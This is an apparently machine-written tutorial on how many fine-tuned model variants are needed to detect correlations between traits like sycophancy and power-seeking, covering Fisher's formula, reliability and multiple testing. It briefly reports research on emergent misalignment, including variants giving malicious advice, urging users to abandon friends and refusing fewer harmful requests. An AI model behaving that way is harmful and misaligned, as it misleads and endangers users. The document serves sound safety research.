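# How Many Fine-Tuned Model Variants Are Needed to Detect a Trait Correlation

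## What it means for two traits to be correlated across model variants

Language models differ in traits such as how much they flatter users or how readily they help with harmful requests. Researchers have found that these traits often change together, and that training that changes one can unintentionally change others. To find out which traits go together, researchers can make many versions of a model, measure two traits in each, and calculate whether versions that score high on one also tend to score high on the other. How reliable the result is depends heavily on the number of versions.

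### Making and scoring a variant

Fine-tuning takes an existing model, called the base model, and trains it further, usually briefly, on new examples. For each example question, the training software compares what the model would answer with the example answer, then adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the example answer slightly more likely. The dataset and training settings together form a recipe, and each run of a recipe produces one variant. A random seed fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the order of the examples, so running the same recipe with a new seed produces a different but closely related variant.

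Fine-tuning a variant doesn't require changing all the weights. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A model's weights are stored in large tables, or matrices. For a weight matrix W, the method adds two thin matrices, B and A, and the model computes with W + BA instead of W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows (a "rank" of 32), together they hold 262,144 numbers, one sixty-fourth as many. B starts as all zeros, so every variant begins as an exact copy of the base model. A starts with random values, which is one way the seed affects a variant.

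Hu and colleagues cut the storage needed for each adapted version of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred variants plus the base model then take about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

A variant's trait score comes from a test. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, wrote at least 100 test questions for each of 24 traits, including sycophancy and power-seeking. A judge model, which is another language model with written scoring instructions, first checked whether each answer gave any evidence about the trait. If it did, the judge rated the answer from 0 to 100. The trait score is an average of those ratings (after a transformation that stretches the two ends of the scale). A simpler method is to count the responses that show the behaviour.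 Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, put 10 questions to a model 10 times each and had a judge model mark whether the behaviour was present in each of the 100 responses.

A score like this depends on the judge as well as on the variant. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same responses under different judge models and different rules for borderline cases, and the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. This matters less for a correlation as long as one judge with one set of instructions scores every variant, because adding ten points to every score doesn't change the correlation. Errors that differ from variant to variant do distort it, and a later section shows by how much.

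### What counts as the sample

The October 2026 paper *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* covers three fine-tuned models, one each for medicine, finance and sports. Each model answered 168 prompts eight times, which makes 1,344 responses per model and 4,032 altogether. That is plenty to estimate how often each of these models misbehaves (26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time), but the sample size for a correlation between two traits across variants is only three. Each variant supplies one point on the scatter plot, and extra responses only make that point's position more precise.

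Biologists have long struggled with pseudoreplication, which means counting repeated measurements of one subject as if they came from separate subjects. It produces false findings because it makes the evidence look stronger than it is. In *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?*, Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018) imagine a researcher who thinks male mice have heavier brains than female mice. The researcher could get ten numbers by weighing one male brain and one female brain five times each, or by weighing five brains of each sex once. Only the second design tests for a difference between the sexes, because repeated weighings don't add to the number of mice. When Lazic and colleagues checked 200 animal studies that treated parents and measured offspring, 22% had replicated the right thing, 46% had not, and the rest gave too little information to tell.

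Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, gives the same warning for psychological studies of language models. Lin wants researchers to fix the unit of analysis before they start, and to average the responses up to that unit when the unit is what the claim is about. Here the unit is the variant. (Whether two variants from one recipe deserve to count as two is a harder matter, which comes later.)

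### Pearson's r on six variants

Suppose a group has made six variants and scored each on two traits. The scores are invented.

| Variant | Sycophancy | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 22 |
| 2 | 30 | 15 |
| 3 | 40 | 30 |
| 4 | 50 | 18 |
| 5 | 60 | 35 |
| 6 | 70 | 30 |

The usual measure of how closely two such columns follow each other is Pearson's correlation coefficient, r. It runs from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no linear relation) to +1 (a perfect rising line):

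r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x is a variant's sycophancy score, y is its power-seeking score, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the two columns, 45 and 25. Variant 1 is 25 below average on sycophancy and 3 below on power-seeking, so it contributes (−25) × (−3) = 75 to the top of the fraction. A variant that is above average on both traits or below average on both raises the sum, and one that is above on one and below on the other, like variant 4, lowers it. The six contributions add up to 440. The squared distances from the average add up to 1,750 for sycophancy and 308 for power-seeking. The square root of the product of these two sums is about 734, so r ≈ 440/734 ≈ 0.60.

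With only six variants, an 18-point change in one score can eliminate the correlation or make it strong. If variant 6 had scored 12 on power-seeking instead of 30, r would have been −0.01 instead of 0.60. If it had scored 48, r would have been 0.77. In a study of sixty variants, made by copying this table ten times, the same 18-point drop in one score would lower r only from 0.60 to 0.53.

### Training on one trait and varying with another

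Emergent misalignment is the best-known case in which training a model on one behaviour also changes others. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and also produced it with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked for ten quick ways to make money, a variant trained on wrong car-maintenance advice listed robbing a bank first. Training on correct answers in the same subjects had no such effect.

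Some of the misalignment these tests detect may come from unusual training of any kind. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless but odd material, such as unpopular aesthetic preferences, and the judge still marked about 5% of coherent responses as misaligned. The rates for the medicine, finance and sports models are well above that, though the models and judges differ.

Hahm and colleagues created a connection between two behaviours themselves. They generated 1,000 documents about a fictitious character with two habits and trained a model on them, mixed with ordinary web text. One such character, Ducky, explains science in the voice of a rubber duck and urges people to give up their human friends. The researchers then used LoRA to fine-tune the model on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only the duck voice, and the model also began urging people to give up their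 friends. Across three characters and two models, the behaviour left out of the fine-tuning data appeared in 0% of responses after either the documents or the fine-tuning alone, and in 23% to 93% after both. When the researchers instead followed the documents with fine-tuning on a similar behaviour, such as explaining science like a schoolteacher, it appeared in at most 10% of responses. They tested this with only one of the two models. They call the relationship between the two original behaviours a behavioural coupling.

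In all of these interventions, someone trains a model on one behaviour and looks at what happens to another. A correlation across variants instead describes which scores occur together in some population of variants, whatever made them that way. It has no direction, since r between sycophancy and power-seeking equals r between power-seeking and sycophancy. The effects of interventions, by contrast, often depend on which trait is trained. When Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned the Ducky model on hostility to friendship, the duck voice stayed at 0%, although for the other two characters the coupling worked in both directions.

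Hunter and colleagues tested, for many pairs of traits, whether the effect of training for one trait on the other predicted the effect in the reverse direction. The predictions barely tracked the results for ordinary fine-tuning on examples, with a rank correlation of 0.18. They were better for reinforcement learning with the judge's score as the reward, with a rank correlation of 0.56.

The two questions can have answers of opposite sign. In a set of ten Ducky variants trained on the duck voice and ten that have only read the documents, the first ten show both the voice and hostility to friendship, and the others show neither, so r is strongly positive. Replacing the document-only variants with ten trained on hostility to friendship makes r negative, because the new variants score 100% on hostility and 0% on the voice, while the duck-voiced ones score high on the voice and somewhat lower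 on hostility. The coupling inside the models is the same in both cases.

Two traits can also be correlated because something else changes both. Hunter and colleagues found that one of their models, Qwen3.5-9B, tended to claim to be sentient more often and refuse fewer harmful requests whatever trait they trained it for. Among variants that had shifted this way by different amounts, those that claimed sentience more often would also refuse less, even if neither trait influenced the other.

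The correlation is what someone needs if they have a variant of unknown origin, can easily test it for sycophancy, and want to know whether to worry about power-seeking. Someone choosing training data needs to know what effect the training will have.

### Significance, power and Cohen's labels

The six invented variants gave r = 0.60, but they are only a sample. The true correlation is the one that would result from measuring every member of the population they came from without noise. A significance test calculates how often a sample of this size would give an r at least as far from zero as the one observed if the true correlation were zero. For six variants and r = 0.60, this would happen about 21% of the time if the scores are roughly normally distributed, which is too often to rule out luck.

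By convention, researchers call a result significant when that figure is below 5%, the significance level. With six variants, r has to be above 0.81 or below -0.81. With three, it has to be above 0.997 or below -0.997. The medicine, finance and sports models also had scores on a second measure of misalignment, how far their preference shifted towards a fixed set of bad answers. The two measures correlate at 0.75 across the three models, which is well short of 0.997 and could easily be due to chance.

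A false positive is a significant result when the true correlation is zero. The significance level sets how often this happens and applies to each test separately, so a study that tested all 276 pairs of 24 traits at 5% would produce about 14 false positives on average if no two traits were related. A false negative is a real correlation that the study fails to detect. Power is the probability of avoiding a false negative when the true correlation has a stated size. Glaser, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A tutorial for calculating field-specific effect size distributions*, give 80% as the typical target and note that some researchers argue for 90% or 95%. Power rises with the number of variants and with the size of the true correlation, so researchers need to decide what size of correlation is worth detecting before they can plan a study.

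Most people use the labels of the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who called a correlation of 0.1 small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one trait that goes along with the other, so these correspond to 1%, 9% and 25%. His *A power primer* (1992) has tables of the sample sizes that give 80% power at each level. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019), in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, trace where the labels came from. Cohen wanted a medium effect to be one "likely to be visible to the naked eye of a careful observer", and he placed small and large equally far from medium on a scale for differences between groups. He admitted that the values were "somewhat arbitrary".

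Glaser and colleagues point out that Cohen also meant his benchmarks as a last resort for researchers with no earlier results to go by. Earlier results, where they exist, often don't match his benchmarks. For research on differences between people, Glaser and colleagues cite 0.11, 0.19 and 0.29 as small, typical and large correlations, so Cohen's "medium" would count as large there. Published effects also tend to be too big. Schäfer and Schwarz found a median effect of 0.36 in ordinary psychology papers and 0.16 in those whose authors had registered their plans in advance.

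There is some evidence that traits are more strongly correlated across fine-tuned models than across people. Hunter and colleagues pooled 73 to 89 altered versions of each of three models, some fine-tuned and some only prompted, and looked for groups of traits that rise and fall together. Sycophancy and power-seeking fell in the same group. Their loadings on the group's shared factor (0.73 and 0.81) imply a correlation of about 0.59 from that factor alone, which is large by any common standard. But Hunter and colleagues deliberately pushed these models hard towards one trait after another, and variants from everyday fine-tuning may well differ from each other much less.

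## How many variants a small, medium or large correlation requires

Detecting a true correlation of 0.3 with 80% power takes about 85 variants. A correlation of 0.1 takes 783, and one of 0.5 takes about 29. These are minimums because they assume that the study tests a single pair of traits, the variants are independent, and the trait scores contain no noise. Noise shrinks the observed correlation, as the next section explains.

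### Fisher's transformation

To work out the number of variants, a researcher has to know how much r varies from one sample to the next. That is awkward to describe for r itself, because r can't go above 1. If the true correlation is 0.9, a sample can come out much too low but only slightly too high, so the possible values form a lopsided curve. It is also a much narrower curve than for a true correlation of zero. The statistician Ronald Fisher got around this about a century ago by converting r into another quantity, z:

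z = atanh(r) = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and atanh is a standard spreadsheet function. It barely changes small correlations (0.1 becomes 0.100) and stretches large ones (0.5 becomes 0.549 and 0.9 becomes 1.472). If the scores are normally distributed, z is nearly normally distributed, with a mean close to the atanh of the true correlation. Its standard deviation from sample to sample, called the standard error, is 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of variants. The standard error is therefore 0.2 with 28 variants and 0.1 with 103, whatever the true correlation.

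StatsDirect's *Sample Size for Pearson's Correlation*, a help page for a statistics program, goes from there to a sample size. A result is significant at the two-sided 5% level if z lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. When the true correlation is r, the values of z centre on atanh(r), and 80% of them lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below that centre. For 80% of studies to pass the test, atanh(r) therefore has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. Solving for n gives

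n = 3 + [(1.96 + 0.84)/atanh(r)]²

For r = 0.3, (1 + r)/(1 − r) is 1.3/0.7, or 1.857, and half its natural logarithm is 0.3095. Dividing 2.80 by 0.3095 gives 9.05. Squaring that gives 81.9, and adding 3 gives 84.9, which rounds up to 85 variants. For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84, so 2.80 becomes 3.24 and the answer is 113 variants.

| True correlation | Variants for 80% power | Variants for 90% power |
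|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 783 | 1,047 |
| 0.2 | 194 | 259 |
| 0.3 | 85 | 113 |
| 0.4 | 47 | 62 |
| 0.5 | 29 | 38 |
| 0.7 | 14 | 17 |

The 90% column agrees with the *Table of sample sizes required* from MRC CBU, a brain-research unit in Cambridge. MRC CBU also passes on a rule of thumb for 80% power, 8/r², which gives 89 variants for a correlation of 0.3 and 800 for 0.1. Halving the correlation roughly quadruples the number of variants needed, while going from 80% to 90% power requires only about a third more.

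Sources differ slightly on how many variants are needed to detect r = 0.5. *A power primer* gives 28, UC Davis Health's *Correlation* gives 29 using G*Power, and StatsDirect's procedure would give 30. The formula gives 29.01, and 29 variants have 79.98% power, so a strict rule rounds up to 30. But the formula does not account for z averaging slightly more than atanh(r) in small samples. With that correction and the t test Cohen used for his table, 28 variants have just under 80% power and 29 have about 81%. These differences should not affect anyone's plans, because one more variant adds little power. In StatsDirect's example for a correlation of 0.4, the 47th variant raises power from 79.3% to 80.2%.

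### What a fixed number of variants can detect

The budget often fixes the number of variants, n. Solving the formula for the correlation then gives the smallest true correlation that a study with n variants can detect with 80% power, which is tanh(2.80/√(n − 3)), where tanh is the inverse of atanh.

| Variants | Smallest observed r that is significant | Smallest true r detectable with 80% power | Power if the true r is 0.3 |
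|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 13% |
| 25 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 31% |
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 56% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 86% |

A study with ten variants can reliably detect only correlations strong enough to be obvious on a scatter plot. If the true correlation is 0.3, the study will usually miss it, and when it does detect the correlation, the estimate will be at least twice the true value (discussed in a later section).

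Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, scored 79 language models on imagination and hallucination, and simulated 10,000 studies of that size to see what correlations theirs could detect. A single test reached 80% power at a correlation of 0.31, the same value the formula gives.

*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.16 across six models. By the formula, the smallest correlation that six models can reliably detect is 0.92. The paper calls its result inconclusive and notes that detecting a correlation of 0.5 would take about 29 models. It recommends that future work use at least 15 to 20 models, but 15 models have only about 48% power to detect a correlation of 0.5, and 20 have about 62%.

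A non-significant result is informative only about correlations that the study had a good chance of detecting. *T-FIX* (2025), a paper on how well language models' explanations match experts' reasoning, found mostly non-significant correlations between that match and the models' accuracy. Its power calculation for a sample of 100 gives 86% power to detect a true correlation of 0.3, as in the table above, so the results are a good reason to doubt a correlation of 0.3 or more. But each test had only about an even chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.2. The paper's conclusion that match and accuracy are "largely independent" therefore rests on similar results across seven tasks and four ways of prompting, rather than on the power of any one test.

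### Measuring a correlation takes more variants than detecting it

Suppose a study of 85 variants observes an r of 0.3. Its z is 0.3095, with a standard error of 1/√82, or 0.110. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, from 0.093 to 0.526, and converting these limits back to correlations gives 0.09 to 0.48. This is enough to conclude that the traits are positively correlated, but not to determine whether the correlation is small or nearly large by Cohen's standards.

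*Sample Size for Pilot Studies and Precision Driven Experiments* (Sorzano, Tabas-Madrid and colleagues, 2017) gives the sample sizes for narrower intervals. For an observed correlation of 0.3, an interval of plus or minus 0.1 requires 320 observations, nearly four times as many as detection at 80% power, and plus or minus 0.05 requires 1,274. Strong correlations require fewer observations to measure as well as to detect. An interval of plus or minus 0.1 requires 219 observations for a correlation of 0.5 and 105 for 0.7.

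The best-known advice on measuring correlations, from Schönbrodt and Perugini (2013) in *At what sample size do correlations stabilize?*, is to collect about 250 observations. They had watched a correlation change as people filled in an online questionnaire. It was 0.69 after 20 people and 0.26 after 274, and it didn't settle within 0.1 of its final value until the 161st person.

Schönbrodt and Perugini tested how many cases a correlation estimate needs before it settles. They simulated a population of a million cases with a known correlation and drew 100,000 samples from it. They built up each sample one case at a time to 1,000, recalculating r at every step from the 20th case onwards, and recorded the point after which r stayed within 0.1 of the true value. With a true correlation of 0.2, 80% of the samples had settled by 238 cases and 95% by 446. They rounded the 238 up and advised that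 samples should approach 250. They chose 0.2 because the average published correlation in social and personality psychology is 0.21. Stronger correlations settled sooner, with the same 80% share reached by 212 cases at 0.3, 143 at 0.5 and 65 at 0.7.

Their code contained a mistake. The paper described the permitted band as 0.1 either side in units of Fisher's z, but a misplaced parenthesis made the program measure it in units of r. Schönbrodt, under the name nicebread, published a corrected version online in *corEvol*, with results for both units. The original numbers apply to a band in units of r, while a band in units of z gives about 260 for every true correlation, because the spread of z doesn't depend on the correlation. The authors now argue that units of r are the better choice. *Introducing fastpos*, by Titz, reproduced the table with a program about 570 times faster. The original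 numbers were slightly too low because the code had left out samples that never settled, but at a true correlation of 0.1 the correction only raises 252 to 253.

So the correction hardly matters to someone planning a study. The definition of stability matters more, because it requires r to stay inside the band however many cases the researcher adds later. A group that trains a fixed number of variants and then stops doesn't need that. For an 80% chance that its final r lands within 0.1 of the true correlation, about 152 variants are enough if the true correlation is 0.2, and about 137 if it is 0.3.

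### Skewed scores and scores piled at zero

These numbers assume that both traits are roughly normally distributed across variants, but scores for bad behaviour often aren't. Most variants may never show the behaviour while a few show it constantly, so those few can determine r.

One remedy is Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each score with its rank, from 1 for the lowest to n for the highest, and calculates r from the ranks. The most extreme variant is then only one step above the next. When the scores are normally distributed, ranking reduces power somewhat, because a Pearson correlation of 0.3 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.29 and the Spearman estimate is slightly more variable. In MRC CBU's table, detecting a correlation of 0.3 with 90% power takes 130 observations with Spearman's method, compared with 113 with Pearson's. Increasing the 85 variants needed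 for 80% power by the same proportion gives about 98. The proportional increase is larger for stronger correlations. *STAMP* (2026), which compares ways of predicting how well models will do on unfamiliar data, reports 68% power for a rank correlation of 0.5 across 27 models, while Fisher's formula gives 77% for a Pearson correlation of the same size.

*Comparing the Pearson and Spearman Correlation Coefficients Across Distributions and Sample Sizes* (de Winter, Gosling and Potter, 2016) found that when scores have heavy tails or outliers, using Spearman's rank correlation instead of Pearson's could reduce the standard deviation of the estimate by about 20%. Getting the same reduction by adding variants would take 56% more of them. Ranking requires no extra training, and it loses little precision when it isn't needed.

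A variation replaces each rank with the value it would have in a normal distribution, then calculates Pearson's r. *Testing the significance of a correlation with nonnormal data* (2012) compares 12 methods. Transformations of this kind gave the fewest false positives and false negatives in most samples of 20 or more.

For samples of 10 or fewer with extremely non-normal scores, the same comparison often favours a permutation test, which assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. XYZ Homework's *Randomization Association*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, describes the procedure, which is to keep one column of scores fixed, rearrange the other, and count the arrangements that give a correlation at least as strong as the real one. The six invented variants from the previous section had r = 0.60. Their power-seeking scores can go in 720 different orders, and 152 of these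 give an r at least as far from zero as 0.60. That is 21%, the same as the ordinary test gave. Three variants have only six possible orders, and since the strongest positive and the strongest negative arrangement both count, the result can never be below 33%. With four variants it can't be below 8%, so this test can never give a significant result with three or four variants.

Researchers often use a bootstrap to get a confidence interval for r. They draw n variants at random from the n they have, allowing repeats, calculate r, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. The bootstrap needs a fair number of variants to work well. DelosReyes and Padilla (2021), in *Estimation of Correlation Confidence Intervals Via the Bootstrap*, found it acceptable when one of the two variables was normal, but only for samples above 200 when neither was.

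If 60 of 85 variants score exactly zero for power-seeking, they all share one rank, and none of these methods can recover the differences between them. Suppose power-seeking is normally distributed across variants, but the test questions are too mild to detect it in the lowest 70%, which all score zero. A true correlation of 0.3 with another, fully measured trait then shrinks to 0.22, and the number of variants needed rises from 85 to about 157. Tang and colleagues had this problem with five of their 16 imagination and hallucination scores. On each of the five, more than half of the outputs were at the bottom of the scale, which they note compresses the correlations those scores can show.

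Hunter and colleagues treat a trait as being at the floor or ceiling if more than half of the base model's ratings are at most 5 or at least 95 out of 100, because training can then move it in only one direction. They use this rule to drop uninformative comparisons when they test whether effects between traits are symmetric. They also stretch the ends of the scale by converting each rating s to the logarithm of (s + 0.5)/(100.5 − s), so the step from 0 to 1 counts about 28 times as much as the step from 50 to 51. This separates variants that would otherwise crowd together near zero, but it also gives a lot of weight to whether the judge happened to write 0 or 1. Harder test questions, which more variants would fail, are a better solution if someone can write them.

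### Testing in one direction

A one-sided test can detect a correlation in only one direction, positive or negative, so it requires fewer variants. At 80% power, detecting a correlation of 0.3 takes 68 variants, compared with 85 for a two-sided test. Using the smaller number is legitimate if the researchers chose the direction in advance and would treat even a strong correlation in the other direction as no finding.

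StatsDirect considers a one-sided test rarely appropriate, since an effect in the unexpected direction is almost always of interest. This objection applies strongly to model traits, because people's expectations about them are often wrong. Hunter and colleagues found that training models to be cooperative made them less agreeable and more willing to help with harmful requests, the opposite of what studies of human personality would have predicted. A one-sided test based on the human pattern could not have detected this effect.

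### Testing every pair of traits

A study of 19 traits has 19 × 18/2 = 171 pairs, so testing every pair at the 5% level would produce eight or nine false positives on average if no two traits were related.

The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 171 pairs, each correlation must be significant at the 0.05/171 level, or about 0.03%. This keeps the chance of any false positive in the whole study at 5% or less. In the sample-size formula, 3.62 replaces 1.96, so detecting a correlation of 0.3 requires 3 + [(3.62 + 0.84)/0.3095]², or about 211 variants. A group that planned for one pair and trained 85 variants would have about 21% power to detect each correlation of 0.3.

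The number of variants required rises quickly over the first few traits and slowly after that. Five traits, which make 10 pairs, already need 142 variants. Going from 19 traits to 24 adds 105 pairs but raises the requirement only from 211 to 223. So a group already planning to correct for testing many pairs loses little by measuring a few more traits, apart from the expense of the measurements. For studies that test several hypotheses, *A power primer* suggests a flat 1% level, at which a correlation of 0.3 needs 125 observations. With 171 pairs and no real correlations, that level would still produce one or two false positives on average.

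Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never finds fewer correlations, so there is no reason to prefer Bonferroni. The researcher orders the pairs by p-value, the probability that the significance test gives for each pair, and tests the smallest at 0.05/171, the next at 0.05/170, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Holm's method saves few variants, however. Even after 40 pairs have passed, the threshold for the next is 0.05/131, and a correlation of 0.3 needs about 205 variants instead of 211.

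Controlling the false discovery rate saves far more because its guarantee is weaker. It allows some false positives, as long as they average no more than, say, 5% of the significant results. The usual method, by Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg, also puts the p-values in order. It compares the smallest with 5% × 1/171, the second smallest with 5% × 2/171, and so on up to 5% for the largest, then finds the largest p-value that is below its threshold. The pair with that p-value and every pair with a smaller one count as significant.

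The number of variants this method needs depends on how many of the correlations are real, which the researchers don't know. *Dark Personality Traits and Online Toxicity* (2025), a study of 114 Reddit users, points out that the method has no single smallest detectable correlation. The study instead used simulations in which a quarter of the correlations were 0.3 and the rest were zero.

The same assumption gives a rough answer for 171 trait pairs. About 43 of the correlations would be real. A study that detected 80% of them would find 34, plus one or two false positives, so about 36 pairs would be significant. The threshold for the 36th p-value is 5% × 36/171, or about 1%, which is about 35 times looser than Bonferroni's. Fisher's formula with that threshold gives about 124 variants. The study would need about 147 variants if only a tenth of the correlations were real, or about 108 if half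 were.

Tang and colleagues used this kind of control on 189 pairings of imagination and hallucination scores. They also required each correlation to pass two further tests, one allowing for components the two scores share and the other for the models' general ability. Only 23 correlations passed, and 22 of these were negative. A Bonferroni correction would have been severe for a panel of their size. With 79 models, correcting for just 63 of the pairings raises the smallest detectable correlation from 0.31 to 0.45.

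The choice between false-discovery control and Holm's method depends on what the study is for. False-discovery control suits a map of which traits tend to go together, where a few wrong entries are acceptable. Holm's method is safer if a developer is going to stop testing for power-seeking because sycophancy supposedly predicts it, since that one pair has to be right. Naming the pair in advance and testing it on its own is better still, and brings the requirement back down to 85 variants. False-discovery control keeps the share of false positives among reported correlations to 5% only on average over many studies, so the share in any one study can be higher. Each trait appears in 18 of the 171 pairs, so a single variant with an extreme score on one trait can produce several false positives at once.

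### Choosing the correlation to plan for

The calculations so far depend on the size of the true correlation, which the researchers have to supply. A pilot study gives a poor estimate of it because the sample is small. Sorzano and colleagues show that if 10 observations give an r of 0.5, the 95% interval runs from −0.19 to 0.86. Schönbrodt and Perugini give the example of a correlation of 0.40 from 25 people, which is statistically significant but has a 90% interval from 0.07 to 0.65. A replication with 80% power would need 1,599 people if the true correlation were 0.07, but 16 if it were 0.65.

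Estimates from larger studies may come from a different population. Hunter and colleagues' deliberately altered models imply a correlation of about 0.59 between sycophancy and power-seeking, which would require only about 20 variants to detect. If the true correlation among ordinary fine-tuned variants is 0.3, a study of 20 would have about a 25% chance of detecting it.

It is better to plan for the smallest correlation that would change what someone does. In UC Davis Health's worked example, a researcher studying whether a substance in the blood is related to artery disease decides that a correlation below 0.5 wouldn't matter clinically, and calculates the sample size needed to detect 0.5. The study will have more power than planned if the true correlation is larger, and although it may miss a smaller one, the researcher has already decided that a smaller one wouldn't matter.

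One way to judge the size of a correlation between model traits is to imagine using one trait to screen for the other. Suppose a developer tests many variants for sycophancy and sends the most sycophantic tenth for a more expensive power-seeking test. If the traits are unrelated, 10% of the variants sent will be among the most power-seeking tenth of all variants. The table shows how much higher that percentage would be at various correlations if the traits are normally distributed.

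| True correlation | Share of the most sycophantic tenth who are also in the most power-seeking tenth | Variants to detect the correlation with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13% | 783 |
| 0.3 | 22% | 85 |
| 0.5 | 32% | 29 |
| 0.7 | 47% | 14 |

A correlation of 0.1 is nearly useless for screening, and training 783 variants to detect it would be a waste. A correlation of 0.3 doubles the developer's chances of finding the most power-seeking variants, which may be worth having if the power-seeking test is expensive. But even at 0.7, the screening would miss about half of those variants. A developer who wanted to replace the power-seeking test would need a much stronger correlation, and would have to estimate it accurately as well as show that it is significant.

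The smallest correlation worth detecting depends on the purpose of the study. A researcher testing a theory that two traits have a common cause inside the model might care about a correlation of 0.2, which would require 194 variants. If the budget covers only 50, the researcher can still run the study but should say beforehand that it can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.39 or more. A small pilot is still worthwhile, because ten variants are often enough to reveal whether the scores pile up at zero, a problem the researcher can fix before training the rest.

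## How unreliable trait scores raise the number

Noise in the trait scores makes the observed correlation smaller than the true one, and smaller correlations take more variants to detect. Detecting a true correlation of 0.3 takes 85 variants if the scores contain no noise, 176 if 30% of the variation in each score is noise, and 347 if half of it is.

### Reliability and attenuation

Suppose a researcher tests one variant for sycophancy twice, with fresh responses each time, and gets 42 and then 47. The variant hasn't changed, so the difference is noise. Psychologists, who have dealt with this problem in exams and questionnaires for over a century, treat each score as a true score plus an error. The true score is the average that would result from repeating the measurement endlessly, and the error changes from one repetition to the next. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the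 variances (squared standard deviations) of the two simply add up. Reliability is the true scores' share of the total:

reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

A reliability of 1 means that there is no noise, and 0 means that there is nothing else.

Noise weakens a correlation because it increases the bottom of the fraction for r but not the top. The top adds up products of the two traits' distances from their averages. If the errors in one trait are unrelated to anything about the other, the products they contribute are as often negative as positive and tend to cancel out. The bottom contains squared distances, which errors can only increase on average. Each trait's variance rises to its true variance divided by its reliability, so

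observed r = true r × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Charles Spearman published this formula in 1904, and statisticians call the shrinkage attenuation. When both scores have a reliability of 0.7, a true correlation of 0.3 shrinks to 0.21. The number of variants needed is roughly proportional to 1/r², so it grows roughly as one over the product of the two reliabilities. It roughly doubles when both reliabilities are 0.7 and quadruples when both are 0.5. The figures in the table come from putting the attenuated correlation into Fisher's formula for 80% power.

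| True correlation | Both reliabilities 1 | Both reliabilities 0.7 | Both reliabilities 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 783 | 1,600 | 3,138 |
| 0.3 | 85 | 176 | 347 |
| 0.5 | 29 | 62 | 124 |

*How to Enhance the Power to Detect Brain–Behavior Correlations With Limited Resources* reports the same increase in required sample size for brain research. At slightly higher power, about 85%, reliabilities of 0.7 raise the sample needed to detect a true correlation of 0.3 from 97 people to 201.

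If a group ignores noise and trains 85 variants, its study has 49% power instead of 80% when both trait scores have a reliability of 0.7, and 28% when both have a reliability of 0.5. With a Bonferroni correction for all 171 pairs of 19 traits, reliabilities of 0.7 raise the requirement from 211 variants to about 440. Even if the sycophancy score is perfect, a reliability of 0.5 for the power-seeking score raises the requirement for testing that one pair from 85 variants to 173.

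Conventional labels for reliability are too generous for this purpose. *The reliability paradox* notes that a reliability of 0.6 is good by commonly cited criteria, though researchers developing treatments have asked for at least 0.7 and ideally 0.9. *Are we capturing individual differences?* measured reliabilities of 0.77 and 0.60 for scores from two tests of social ability, which both typically count as good. With those reliabilities, detecting a true correlation of 0.3 takes 187 observations.

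Ellis (2012) argues in *A standard for test reliability in group research* that a significance test needs no minimum reliability, because a researcher can always make up for noise with more subjects. In Ellis's example, detecting a true difference of 0.8 standard deviations between two group averages takes 42 subjects with a perfectly reliable test and 388 with a reliability of 0.10. The argument is correct, but noise in either of the two scores weakens a measured correlation. If both scores had a reliability of 0.10, detecting a true correlation of 0.3 would take about 8,700 variants.

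### Reliability depends on how much the variants differ

The same test can be reliable for one set of variants and unreliable for another. Suppose each variant gives 100 responses and about 30% of them are sycophantic. Random variation in the responses alone then gives each score an error with a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points (the next section explains why). If the variants' true rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, the reliability is 0.95. If that standard deviation is 5 points, the reliability is 0.54, although the test is just as precise.

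Krajcsi (2026) describes the human equivalent in *Reliability and statistical power*. A test can be less reliable among university students than among people of the same age in general, because students differ less from each other. Krajcsi uses this to explain why some of psychology's most dependable effects produce unreliable scores. In the Stroop task, people are slower to name the colour of a word's ink when the word names another colour. The effect is easy to demonstrate even in a small group, but a person's score on one day often predicts their score on another day poorly, because people differ little compared with the noise in the scores.

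Fine-tuning can produce the same situation. If a dataset raises sycophancy by about 30 points in every variant, a few variants are enough to show that the dataset works. But those variants may be nearly useless for finding what sycophancy correlates with, because they are all about equally sycophantic.

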